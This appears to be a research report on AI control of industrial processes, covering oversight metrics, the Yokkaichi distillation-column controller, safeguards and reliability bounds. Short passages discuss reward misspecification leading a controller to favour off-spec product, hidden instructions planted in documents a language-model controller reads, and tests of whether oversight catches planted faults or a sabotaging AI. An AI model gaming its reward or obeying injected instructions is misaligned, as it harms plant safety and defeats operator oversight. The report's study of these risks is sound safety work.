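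Counting only setpoint changes would also miss much of what operators do. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, write that operators can intervene in other ways, such as switching a loop to manual, moving a valve directly, or changing the limits or cost figures that a predictive controller uses. They estimate that operators make hundreds of interventions per shift.

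### How often controllers are on

Published figures mostly concern the service factor or something close to it. Desborough and Miller worked for Honeywell, which sells control systems, and drew on its data from 26,000 PID controllers. *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* (Nash, 2020) uses data from 116 plants that were customers of Control Station, the monitoring software company Nash runs. It compares the results with a well-known 1993 estimate by David Ender, the president of another control company. For advanced process control, Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* quotes a survey by Shell and a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking firm Solomon. The survey and the study are both probably about twenty years old.

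| Type of control | Source | Sample and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID loops | Ender, quoted by Nash | Projects at hundreds of plants, 1993 | More than 30% in manual |
| PID loops | Desborough and Miller | 26,000 controllers, about 2000 | 36% "open loop" |
| PID loops | Nash | 116 plants, 2020 | 14% mostly outside their normal mode, another 5% occasionally |
| Predictive controllers | Desborough and Miller | Sample not given, about 2000 | Up to 30% inoperative, and a similar share neutralised by tight limits |
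| Advanced process control | Shell, quoted by Oil & Gas Journal | Sample not given | On 86% of the time |
| Advanced process control | Solomon, quoted by Oil & Gas Journal | Ethylene plants, number not given | On 77% of the time |

Some of the fall from 36% to 14% is probably real improvement, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Desborough and Miller counted a loop as open if it was in manual, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30% of the data. Nash's 14% covers only loops that spent most of their time outside their designated mode, so a loop in manual for 40% of the time would count in the first figure but not in the second. Desborough and Miller also counted some loops that are meant to stay in manual, such as a bypass used only at start-up. Nash's plants had bought software for looking after their loops, so they may be better than average.

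Advanced control software can be switched on and still do very little. Oil & Gas Journal describes operators who leave it running but "pinch in" its limits until it can hardly adjust the process. If 30% of predictive controllers are off and another 30% are pinched, a count of those switched on gives 70%, though only 40% are working as intended. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* reports that in some cases, under 10% of installed advanced controls are "activated or optimized". That phrase doesn't separate controls that are switched off from those that are running poorly, and "some cases" could be very few.

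The service factor therefore needs a companion that counts only the hours when the controller had its full range:

$$\text{effective service factor} = \frac{\text{closed-loop hours with full operating limits}}{\text{hours the process was running}}$$

Better data almost certainly exist in private. In 2016, a large refining and chemicals company asked Solomon to evaluate the control systems at 17 of its sites. This grew into a regular comparison across companies, described in Solomon's *PCS Study Value and Participation Grow with Client and Partner Feedback*, which covers PID loops, advanced control, alarm management and, more recently, autonomous operations and unstaffed sites. Solomon does not sell its study reports to the public (Cagnolatti, 2017, *Energy Industry Trends and Insights from Wellhead to Downstream Products*). On those terms, its general refinery study for 2014 covered 313 refineries,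 about 85% of the eligible capacity. Companies will evidently share operating data for comparison if competitors can't tell whose it is, and a statistics office can promise the same anonymity.

### An invented day

Suppose the column runs all day, with two 12-hour shifts, and an AI controller reconsiders its tray setpoint every five minutes. On one hypothetical day, the controller runs in closed loop for 18 hours and makes 216 changes, of which operators override 9. It spends 4 hours in advisory mode, and operators accept 36 of its 48 recommendations. It is off for the remaining 2 hours, and operators enter 6 setpoints.

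| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Service factor | 18 ÷ 24 | 75% |
| Acceptance rate | 36 ÷ 48 | 75% |
| Override rate | 9 ÷ 216 | 4.2% |
| Manual changes per shift | 6 ÷ 2 | 3 |
| Machine's share of decisions, accepted advice counted as human | (216 − 9) ÷ 264 | 78% |
| Machine's share of decisions, accepted advice counted as machine | (216 − 9 + 36) ÷ 264 | 92% |

The percentages in the last two rows are out of the 264 changes and recommendations that came from the AI controller. Including the 6 manual setpoints in the total would lower them to 77% and 90%.

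The machine's share is 78% if the 36 accepted recommendations count as human decisions and 92% if they count as the AI controller's. The operator had the authority to decide, which is a good reason to count them as human. But the controller chose the recommended values, and an operator who clicked "accept" without looking contributed nothing to them. The log is the same whether or not the operator checked the recommendation. For questions of authority, 78% is the right figure, provided the plant publishes the acceptance rate beside it.

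The two hours when the controller was off are also hard to interpret. If an operator switched it off because its moves looked wrong, that was the biggest override of the day, but the override rate leaves it out. At twelve decisions an hour, the controller would have made 24 more, and counting those as overridden raises the rate from 4.2% to 14% (33 of 240). If the controller was off for a software update, 4.2% is correct. The log has to record why the controller was off so that readers can tell which rate applies.

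If someone had pinched the controller's limits, narrowing its range to almost nothing, for 6 of the 18 hours it was on, the service factor would still be 75%, but the effective service factor would be 50%.

### Why few overrides can be good or bad news

An override rate of 4.2% could mean that the AI controller is good or that nobody is checking it. Let *b* be the share of its changes that are bad, *c* the share of bad changes that operators catch, and *f* the share of good changes that they override needlessly. The override rate is then

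$$o = b\,c + (1-b)\,f$$

The log gives *o* but not the other three. Even if operators never override a good change (*f* = 0), very different plants can have the same rate.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in closed loop | 216 | 216 |
| Bad changes | 10 | 45 |
| Bad changes that operators overrode | 9 | 9 |
| Bad changes that operators missed | 1 | 36 |
| Override rate | 4.2% | 4.2% |
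| Share of bad changes caught | 90% | 20% |

A controller can also earn a low override rate by imitating its operators. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe AI controllers that their company, Liveline Technologies, runs in car-parts plants. Liveline trains several control policies (learned rules for choosing setpoints) for each product and deploys the one with the highest score:

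$$S = 0.3\,R + 0.2\,C - 0.5\,|\Delta|$$

*R* is the policy's reward in simulation, *C* measures how comfortably the product stays within specification, and Δ is the average gap between the policy's setpoints and those observed in the plant. Half the weight goes to staying close to established practice. When that term was turned off for six months at one plant, operators overrode 23% of the policies, although all had passed the technical tests. The sample was 15 policies, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number, so presumably three or four were overridden. The 23% can't be compared with the 4.2% above because it is a share of policies, not of setpoint changes.

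The term is sensible, since a controller that operators keep switching off is useless. By the company's figures, its policies still beat well-tuned PID controllers by 10% to 25% on the specification measure. But when a plant selects a controller for agreement with its operators, their agreement is weak evidence that the controller is right.

In the invented day, operators turned down 25% of the recommendations in advisory mode but overrode only 4.2% of the changes in closed loop. If they had overridden changes at the rate they refused advice, they would have overridden 54, not 9. Perhaps in closed loop they miss most of the changes they would have refused if asked, or perhaps they switch to advisory mode when the column is behaving oddly and the advice is worse. A real plant that found a similar gap in its records could test which explanation is right by choosing the advisory hours at random,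 within periods when either mode is safe.

### Planted faults and missed errors

The direct way to measure *c* is to deliberately insert some bad changes and count how many the operators catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test of an AI programming tool that asks permission before running commands. Users approve 97% of its requests, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they would catch a dangerous one, since nearly all the requests may be harmless. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, a research firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check in its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

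The test was harmless because the researchers changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. A plant can copy this in advisory mode by displaying a bad recommendation that the software will discard even if the operator accepts it. This is harder in closed-loop mode, where a planted change would have to reach the column before anyone could override it. Planted faults for that mode belong in a training simulator, though operators may be more alert there because they know it is a drill.

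Twenty planted faults at each site would be enough to distinguish plant A from plant B in the table. Operators would catch about 18 at plant A and 4 at plant B. The 95% confidence intervals for those catch rates are wide, roughly 68% to 99% for plant A and 6% to 44% for plant B, but they don't overlap.

Reviewing past changes shows the mistakes the AI controller actually made, including kinds that nobody thought to plant when testing how well operators catch faults. An engineer could randomly pick 60 of the 207 changes that operators let stand and judge each one from the data available at the time. The engineer would find about 10 bad changes at plant B and most likely none at plant A. Adding the overridden changes to the sample, without telling the engineer which ones they are, would also give an estimate of *f*.

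Comparing product quality in hours with and without overrides is no substitute for the review. Operators step in when something is already wrong, so overrides would look harmful. *Data Quality Over Quantity* describes the same problem in a distillation column. Reflux purifies the top product, but in data from a column under automatic control, high reflux goes with low purity because the operators and the controller both add reflux when purity falls.

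### Measures from other uses of AI

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research, including planted faults and reviews of missed errors. Its most useful idea for a plant is to separate the extent of automation from three aspects of oversight. Capacity is the oversight an organization could carry out, achieved oversight is what it does carry out, and demand is how much the work needs. The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight. Two operators in a control room provide capacity, but achieved oversight depends on whether they look at the tray setpoint. Giving the AI controller wider operating limits raises demand without changing capacity or achieved oversight.

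Two more of their metrics are easy to apply to plants. One is a list of the actions an AI system may take at each level of human approval, including no approval. For a plant, this would be a list of delegated decisions and their operating limits. The other is a survey about AI's part in high-stakes decisions, which companies could build into the approval process. A manager who has just approved a new operating range can say what the AI contributed to that decision far more reliably than they could rate a whole site months later.

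The planted tests need to be adapted for process control. Chan and colleagues want to know whether oversight would catch an AI instructed to sabotage research. For a column, it is more useful to plant faults such as a stuck temperature sensor or a feed unlike anything in the training data. A company can also hold back AI-written code until someone has reviewed it, whereas last week's setpoints have already been used by the time they are reviewed, so the review can only improve later ones.

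Code inspection, the method Cihon and colleagues used on software agents, doesn't require anyone to run the system. The equivalent in a plant is to read the AI controller's configuration, which contains its limits and an easily overlooked rule for what happens when nobody answers a recommendation. In the agent framework that Cihon and colleagues studied, a developer can set an agent to consult a person at every step and also give it an automatic reply that lets it continue after a delay. A plant with the same arrangement could truthfully report that its software asks for approval of every change, even though changes go ahead when nobody responds.

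A system's configuration doesn't show what people do with the information they receive. The three raters agreed only moderately (0.47) on how well users could observe the agents, partly because it was difficult to distinguish logs that help developers from displays that keep users informed. Many plants log every setpoint change, but this counts as oversight only if somebody reads the log.

Usage logs can show some of what surveys miss. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of the same programming tool. Experienced users let it run without any approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had moved from approving the tool's actions to watching it work. A plant that goes from advisory to closed-loop mode may see its override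 rate rise for the same reason, and a manager who treats overrides as failures would misread the increase. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions came because the tool was slow or doing too much. Operators' reasons will be just as varied, so having them choose from a short list of reason codes would make the override rate much more informative.

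### A combined questionnaire

The questionnaire below is original to this report, and no plant has tried it. It covers one delegated decision over one month, so a plant would fill in one copy for the tray setpoint and another for, say, the feed rate. "Never tested" is an acceptable and useful answer to the last two questions.

| | Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 1. What chooses this setpoint: a person, a fixed formula, a model that engineers built, or a system that learned from data or simulation? | Plant manager, checked against the configuration |
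| | 2. For how many running hours was that system in closed-loop mode, in advisory mode and off? | Historian |
| | 3. How many changes did it make without prior approval? How many recommendations did it issue, and how many did operators accept? | Event log |
| **Operating limits** | 4. Between what values may it move the setpoint? | Configuration |
| | 5. For how many closed-loop hours had someone narrowed those limits? | Historian |
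| | 6. Who may widen the limits, and when did someone last do so? | Plant manager and change records |
| | 7. What happens to a recommendation that nobody answers? | Configuration |
| **Oversight** | 8. Who watches this decision, and what else do they watch at the same time? | Operators, not only managers |
| | 9. How many changes did operators override, how often did they switch the system off, and why? | Event log with reason codes |
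| | 10. What was the median time from alarm to action, and how many alarms led to no action? | Event log |
| | 11. In the last test with planted faults, how many did operators catch, and out of how many? | Test records |
| | 12. In the last review of changes that operators let stand, how many should they have overridden, and out of how many? | Review records |

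## Where does AI control production directly, and what keeps it within safe limits?

The best-documented closed-loop AI controller operates two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. It ran for 35 days in early 2022 and has since become part of the plant's routine operation. Other cases come from gas processing, industrial energy supply and motor assembly, and researchers have let language models control small test rigs. At Yokkaichi, much of the safety came from the equipment and procedures around the AI controller. These safeguards matter because weeks or even years without an accident are weak evidence that rare failures won't happen.

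### The column in Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, and the aim is to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow can suddenly disrupt this balance. According to Yokogawa (2022), neither PID control nor advanced process control could maintain it, so operators chose the valve positions and entered them by hand. The AI controller took over that job and, unlike most AI controllers, sets the valve positions directly.

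Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed its algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). It is a type of reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions, receives a score called a reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions lead to the highest total. The total usually gives less weight to later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

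Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. On the column, the reward might be high when the liquid is near its target level and the heater uses little steam. Trial and error on a real column would be dangerous and expensive, so Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller there.

The companies then tested the controller on past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. Next they gave it live data and checked whether the product would stay within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later article with interviews of plant staff, explains that operators typed the AI's proposed valve positions into the control system at this stage, so the controller was in advisory mode. The project had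 begun in August 2020, about 17 months before the controller's 35 days in closed loop, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

During those 840 hours, the column made butadiene that met the plant's standards and went to customers. Yokogawa says people only had to monitor the system and that "basically, no human intervention was required". In the staff interviews, one employee described several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. No one in the article mentions stopping it. The operators could intervene but felt they should ask first, and an override log would not show their doubts.

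After a maintenance shutdown, a new version of the controller began running in April 2022. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR that month, formally adopted the system in March 2023, after it had run for almost a year through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports no problems and a 40% reduction in steam compared with manual control. The 40% applies to the steam used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant must be smaller. The figure also comes from a before-and-after comparison, though weather is unlikely to explain a difference that large over four seasons.

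The controller was still running when Yokogawa published the interviews. It keeps the level within 5% of the target, and the staff would like to narrow that to 2%. They rate its reliability at "100%".

JSR chose the problems for the AI to solve, supplied the plant knowledge and evaluated safety. Yokogawa built the AI system. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block actions unless certain conditions hold. Staff can stop the AI at any time and return to normal operation, which here means moving those two valves by hand, because no conventional controller had ever managed them. The companies also planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned, but Yokogawa's accounts don't list the events that would trigger a return to manual control.

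Almost all of this evidence comes from the vendor, and Yokkaichi is not a typical plant. The vendor and the plant each had a manager who had served on the committee that wrote the Japanese economy ministry's guidelines for evaluating AI reliability in plant safety. An average plant with an average supplier would probably take less care.

### Gas processing, energy supply and motors

The same algorithm now controls part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP agents jointly run the unit that uses amine, a solvent, to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) trained the agents in a simulator and introduced them in three phases, until they controlled the core of the process. Yokogawa's initial results show 10% to 15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. In the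 announcement, Aramco executive Khalid Al Qahtani discusses the company's plans for AI but doesn't confirm any of the figures.

In *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026), the chemical company Evonik describes its own AI system, COMPAS, which runs in advisory mode. Evonik's subsidiary Oxeno uses it at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models on the results. In the production of 1-butene, another hydrocarbon that is hard to separate, COMPAS takes seconds to recommend an efficient way of running the plant, and operators decide whether to follow it. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications.

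That is much less than 40%, but the plants and their starting points differ, so the gap isn't evidence that closed-loop mode saves more. The task is a better basis for choosing a mode. The Yokkaichi staff say a person can't operate both valves at once, so having someone approve every move would defeat the purpose. Finding an economical operating point is slower work, so a plant loses little by asking a person to approve changes.

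The most useful negative result comes from *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which compares a learned controller with a conventional rule-based one on an industrial energy system with heat storage and units that produce both heat and power. The comparison covered 90 simulated days and then three days on the real equipment.

| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real system: rules | Real system: learned |
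|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh (lower is better) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation in heat supply, in kelvin (lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (higher is better) | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

In simulation, the learned controller outperformed the rules on all three measures and cut costs by 18%. On the real system it did worse on all three, with a deviation in heat supply three times that of the rules, even though the researchers had calibrated their simulation model. Three days are too few to settle which controller is cheaper, since a cost difference of 0.3 cents could easily come from demand or weather. The increase from 0.9 to 3.5 kelvin is harder to attribute to those factors.

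In factories that make separate items, AI controllers mostly move machines. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a test on a live electric-motor line at the Pohang factory of Neuromeka, a South Korean robot maker. The robot used learned controllers to pick up, insert and solder parts. Each task needed less than 20 minutes of real-world data, some of it from people demonstrating the right move after the robot had failed. Success meant meeting the line's quality requirements. Unlike a boiling distillation column, the robot could pause, and it did so to protect people working nearby.

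Vendors are bringing AI control to market faster than evidence about it is being published. Global Cement's *Gigaton deploys AI kiln control at CIMPOR's Portuguese plant* reports a deployment at a cement plant. In June 2026, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announced a system for the petrochemical company Borouge International. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), AI functions are a standard part of the version of its CENTUM control system on sale since 19 November 2026. These announcements show that AI control is becoming an ordinary product, but they can't show how often it fails, because companies have little reason to publicise trials they quietly ended.

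### Language-model agents

Language models have controlled real hardware in experiments, but only on a small scale. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which one agent proposes power settings for two heaters on a laboratory kit. Another agent rejects the proposal if it wouldn't bring the average temperature closer to the setpoint, and the system also rejects invalid power values. After a rejection, further agents prompt for a better proposal. After a fixed number of rounds, the system applies the best action it has, apparently even if no proposal has passed every check. This is harmless on a small heater kit, but on a column it would be safer to keep the last accepted setpoint or hand over to a conventional controller.

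*Large Language Models for Control* (2025) does something similar with a physical greenhouse. It compares a model that works only from its prompt with one that can query a database and one that can use predictions of the greenhouse's behavior. In both studies the researchers set the goals, and no product or worker depended on the result.

Speed and connectivity are practical obstacles to direct AI control. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) points out that a cloud-hosted model responds after a variable delay and requires sensitive plant data to leave the site. Its solution is a small model with a separate validator that checks each action. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) connects agents to automation equipment through a digital twin, a running software copy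 of the system. The agents receive descriptions of events and send commands.

A more cautious use is to have the language model choose the three constants in a PID controller's formula and leave the control to the formula. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) finds that a model small enough for a single graphics processor often recommends acceptable constants at the first attempt. It also warns that its benchmark doesn't establish readiness for a plant, since valve limits, measurement noise and errors in the process model still need testing. With this arrangement, engineers can analyse the constants before using them, and the language model can't change them during operation.

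The table sets out who holds authority in four of the cases.

| Case | Who sets the goal | What limits the AI | Who can override it | What ends AI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | JSR, now ENEOS Materials, with Yokogawa | Existing interlocks and safety equipment | Plant staff, by stopping the AI | Staff judgement or a malfunction of the AI system |
| Fadhili gas plant | Presumably Aramco, with Yokogawa | Safety functions of the existing control system | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
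| Marl and Antwerp (advisory mode) | Evonik Oxeno | Operators must accept each recommendation | Operators, by ignoring the advice | Nothing needed, since people already decide |
| Two-heater kit | Researchers | Checks on power values and predicted temperature | Researchers | No handover after failed checks |

### How a learned controller can fail

The most obvious danger is that a learned controller will meet conditions absent from its training. Evonik says that historical data contain only a fraction of a plant's possible states, some of which have never occurred. Simulation can fill many of these gaps, but only for situations the modellers thought of and physics they got right. A PID controller can also perform badly in new conditions, but engineers can read its formula and work out what it will do, while a learned controller may have no rule that simple.

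Faulty sensors cause a different problem. If the thermometer on the example column sticks at 91 °C when the setpoint is 92 °C, a PID controller will keep adding steam, because its integral term grows for as long as the gap lasts. A learned controller that also reads pressures and flows might detect the contradiction if its training included stuck sensors. Otherwise, it will be acting on a combination of readings that was not in its training. A software check that relies on the same thermometer won't detect the error in either case.

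A controller can also maximize its reward and still run the process badly. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute, quoted by Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. Suppose an engineer subtracts one point for each tonne of steam used and five points for each hour of impure product. Making pure product takes 10 tonnes of steam an hour and scores −10, while making impure product takes 4 tonnes and scores −9, so the controller learns to make impure product. Raising the penalty to seven points would fix this, but impure product would score higher again if a change in the feed raised the steam needed for pure product to 12 tonnes an hour.

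Odd behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is bad, however. In the energy study, the learned controller left one of the heat-and-power units completely idle and kept switching the storage between charging and discharging, both in simulation and on the real equipment. At Yokkaichi, some of the AI's valve moves alarmed operators, who later said they had learned from them. An operator who sees a strange move can't always tell whether a bad reward caused it.

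Equipment also changes gradually. Deposits build up in a reboiler, for example, so the same amount of steam delivers less heat each month. An AI controller can compensate by opening the steam valve further, which hides the problem until the valve is fully open. Borghesan and colleagues note that wear and modifications force plants to adapt their automation regularly throughout its life.

In its 2023 announcement about Yokkaichi, Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same AI model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. In a later article, however, it said that a new, more stable version started after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old version still worked and the new one worked better. But operators who want to rely on the first claim should know how long the old version ran on the modified equipment.

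An attacker could imitate any of these failures by falsifying sensor readings, altering the learned model or widening its operating limits. False readings are a particular problem because the AI controller may respond correctly to a situation that doesn't exist. Conventional controllers have the same weakness, but a cloud-hosted language model adds a connection outside the plant. If the model also reads maintenance notes or other documents, someone could hide instructions in them.

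### From the simulator to the shutdown system

Simulation is the cheapest way to find these faults, if engineers include broken sensors, delayed signals and worn equipment as well as normal operation. It also filters out bad controllers. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) trained many controllers on a simulated chemical process, using different settings for the learning algorithm. Of 58 candidates, apparently all of the type that controls the process directly, only two broke the process limits in fewer than 5% of the observed states. A plant that trained only one such controller would probably have got a bad one. Passing in simulation is necessary but not sufficient, as the energy study shows.

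Advisory mode comes next because it gives the AI controller real sensor readings before it can act on its own. At Yokkaichi, operators could object to particular moves at this stage. But when operators reject poor advice, the column never enters the state that the advice would have produced, so nobody finds out whether the AI could have recovered from its own mistake. The first hours in closed loop are therefore still a test, and Fadhili's three phases are a sensible way to limit how much of the plant is involved.

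Hard limits then restrict what the AI controller can do, whatever it has learned. For the example column, software could keep the setpoint between 91.5 and 92.5 °C and allow changes of at most 0.2 °C every five minutes. Crossing the range would take 25 minutes, which gives an operator or a slow purity analyser some time to detect a problem. These limits don't depend on the tray thermometer, so they still hold if its reading sticks. They can't guarantee a safe result, because 92.5 °C may be fine with one feed and too hot with another. Checking the predicted outcome also helps, if the prediction is reliable.

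The study of operating recipes measured how much restricting the AI can reduce limit violations. A recipe is a sequence of steps whose structure engineers fix in advance, and the AI chooses only the numbers in it. The best direct controller broke limits in 1.54% of states, while the recipe-based controllers broke none on the batches tested. At the direct controller's failure rate, the example column would break a limit more than four times a day if it made one decision every five minutes.

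*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes statistical safety, which means staying within limits on average, from hard safety, which means staying within them at every step. Process plants typically need hard safety both during training and in operation, but the usual methods for constrained reinforcement learning mainly offer statistical safety after training. This is a strong argument for enforcing the limits outside the learned controller, so that it cannot violate them to gain a higher reward.

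A fallback controller takes over when the AI stops, answers late or produces an invalid value. Readings outside the range used in training are another good trigger. A PID controller that has been idle with an old setpoint may move the valve abruptly at handover, so it should track the current valve position while it waits. Where conventional control can hold the process, a fallback controller is the most dependable of the ordinary safeguards. The Yokkaichi plant chose AI because conventional control couldn't do the job, so it falls back on people who now seldom practise that job. If a software update goes wrong, the plant can also return to the previous AI model.

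The independent safety shutdown system is the last barrier, and the AI controller must not be able to change the shutdown limits. An AI controller that often causes shutdowns is performing badly, even if every shutdown works.

Safety controllers, which are supposed to work when everything else has failed, can be attacked even if they are independent of the AI. In 2017, malware known as Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down, which led investigators to the intrusion.

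### What a trial without failures can prove

Suppose an AI controller goes through *n* independent trials, each with the same probability *p* of failure. The chance of seeing no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives the "rule of three":

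$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If each day at Yokkaichi counts as a trial and there were no failures, the 35 days give a 95% upper confidence bound of 3/35, or about 8.6%, on the daily failure rate (the exact formula gives 8.2%). The record is thus compatible with a failure on one day in 12. A full year without failure would lower the bound to 0.8% a day, which still allows about three failures a year.

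Dividing the time into smaller units doesn't lower the daily bound. The 840 hours give a bound of 0.36% an hour, which is still 8.6% a day. Counting each valve move would give a much smaller bound per move, but there would be so many moves that the daily bound would stay the same.

The same reasoning shows how useful such a trial is. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chances of seeing none are as follows.

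| True failure rate | Chance of 35 clean days | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 0.7% | Almost none |
| Once a month | 32% | Almost none |
| Once a year | 91% | 37% |
| Once in 10 years | 99% | 90% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The first trial was good evidence that the AI controller didn't fail every week, which was useful to know because the column had needed frequent manual intervention. But it gave little evidence about whether the controller would fail once a year or once in a thousand years. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 plant-years without a failure, such as 100 identical columns running for 30 years.

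Even these figures are generous, because days on one column aren't independent. The 35 days all fell in one winter, so the trial could not have revealed a weakness that appears only in hot weather, and the following year included only one summer. Retraining weakens the record further, because experience with the version from early 2022 counts only partly towards the one that started in April, and the staff were already building another. Their "100%" is a fair description of what they had seen, but no finite record can prove that the controller never fails.

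Deliberately testing a controller in difficult situations produces evidence faster than waiting for them to occur. If a controller survives 300 varied upsets in a simulator, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate per upset, and surviving 3,000 would lower the bound to 0.1%. The bound applies only to the kinds of upset tested, and only if the simulator behaves like the plant. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) belongs to a line of research on searching for the boundary of safe conditions and then certifying a controller conservatively.

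Safeguards also reduce how much anyone has to prove about the AI. Suppose the controller runs the example column for a year without pushing it towards a dangerous limit. The true rate of such pushes could still be as high as three a year. If the shutdown system has passed 300 independent tests, its chance of failing when needed is at most about 1%. Together, these bounds imply at most 0.03 accidents a year, or one every 33 years, with at least 90% confidence. If hard limits on the setpoint also stop nine out of ten dangerous moves, the maximum falls to one accident every 333 years.

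That calculation works only if the layers fail independently. If the AI controller and the shutdown system rely on the same thermometer, and the thermometer sticks while the column overheats, neither system will detect the overheating, despite the 300 successful tests.

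## Can the people who remain catch the machine's mistakes?

People catch some of an automated system's mistakes but miss many of the plausible ones. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 42 engineering students software that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. When the software misdiagnosed one fault, 18 of the 42 accepted its diagnosis. Of 14 students working without the software, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Whether people do better in a real plant depends partly on which oversight job they have.

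### Three oversight roles

A person can oversee the AI controller on the distillation column in three ways, each with different requirements: approving each setpoint, supervising with the power to override, or setting the controller's goals and reviewing the results.

| | Approving each decision | Supervising with power to override | Setting goals and reviewing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to judge one proposal before the next arrives | Enough to notice a bad change, diagnose it and act before it does harm | Hours or days, with no process waiting |
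| Information | The proposal, the current readings and the expected effect | An up-to-date picture of the whole column, and alarms that point to the cause | Complete logs, product quality and energy use |
| Skill | Judging whether a setpoint suits the present feed | Diagnosing faults and running the column by hand | Spotting slow trends and choosing sensible goals and limits |
| Authority | To refuse a proposal | To stop the AI controller without asking anyone | To change its goals and limits or withdraw it |
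| Working fallback | The column keeps the last accepted setpoint | A conventional controller, or an operator in practice | An earlier version of the AI controller, or conventional control |

One missing item can make the oversight role ineffective. For example, the Yokkaichi operators who telephoned before stopping the AI had the authority to stop it but weren't sure that they did.

### How long an operator has

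An AI controller that proposes a setpoint for a column every five minutes makes 144 proposals in a 12-hour shift. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, one column takes 72 minutes and ten columns take the whole shift. Operators can therefore realistically approve a few slow decisions, but not every setpoint in a large plant.

Supervising a process takes less work than controlling it manually, but leaves the operator less time to respond when something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Suppose the column's operator has been busy elsewhere and needs the same time. At 14:00, a faulty AI controller starts raising the setpoint from 91.5 °C by 0.2 °C every five minutes, within operating limits of 91.5 to 92.5 °C.

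| Time | AI controller | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Makes its first bad change, to 91.7 °C | Sees nothing unusual |
| 14:15 | Makes its third, to 92.1 °C | Sees the first effect on purity, at the earliest |
| 14:25 | Reaches the upper limit of 92.5 °C | Is still working out what is happening |
| 14:30 to 14:45 | Stays at the limit | Understands the state of the column |

In this example the operator understands the problem 5 to 20 minutes after the setpoint has reached its limit. The 15 to 30 minute figure is based on custom rather than measured diagnosis times, and someone who has followed the column all day would need less. An operator who suspects a problem can also switch the AI controller off within seconds, but that helps only if the fallback can cope without a diagnosis. If the fault is a stuck thermometer, a PID controller using the same thermometer will do no better.

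The engineer who sets the operating limits should therefore assume that the column may run at either limit for a while before anyone intervenes.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about conventional automation. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to eliminate them. The designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. Those tasks usually include taking over when the process behaves abnormally, which is harder than running it under normal conditions.

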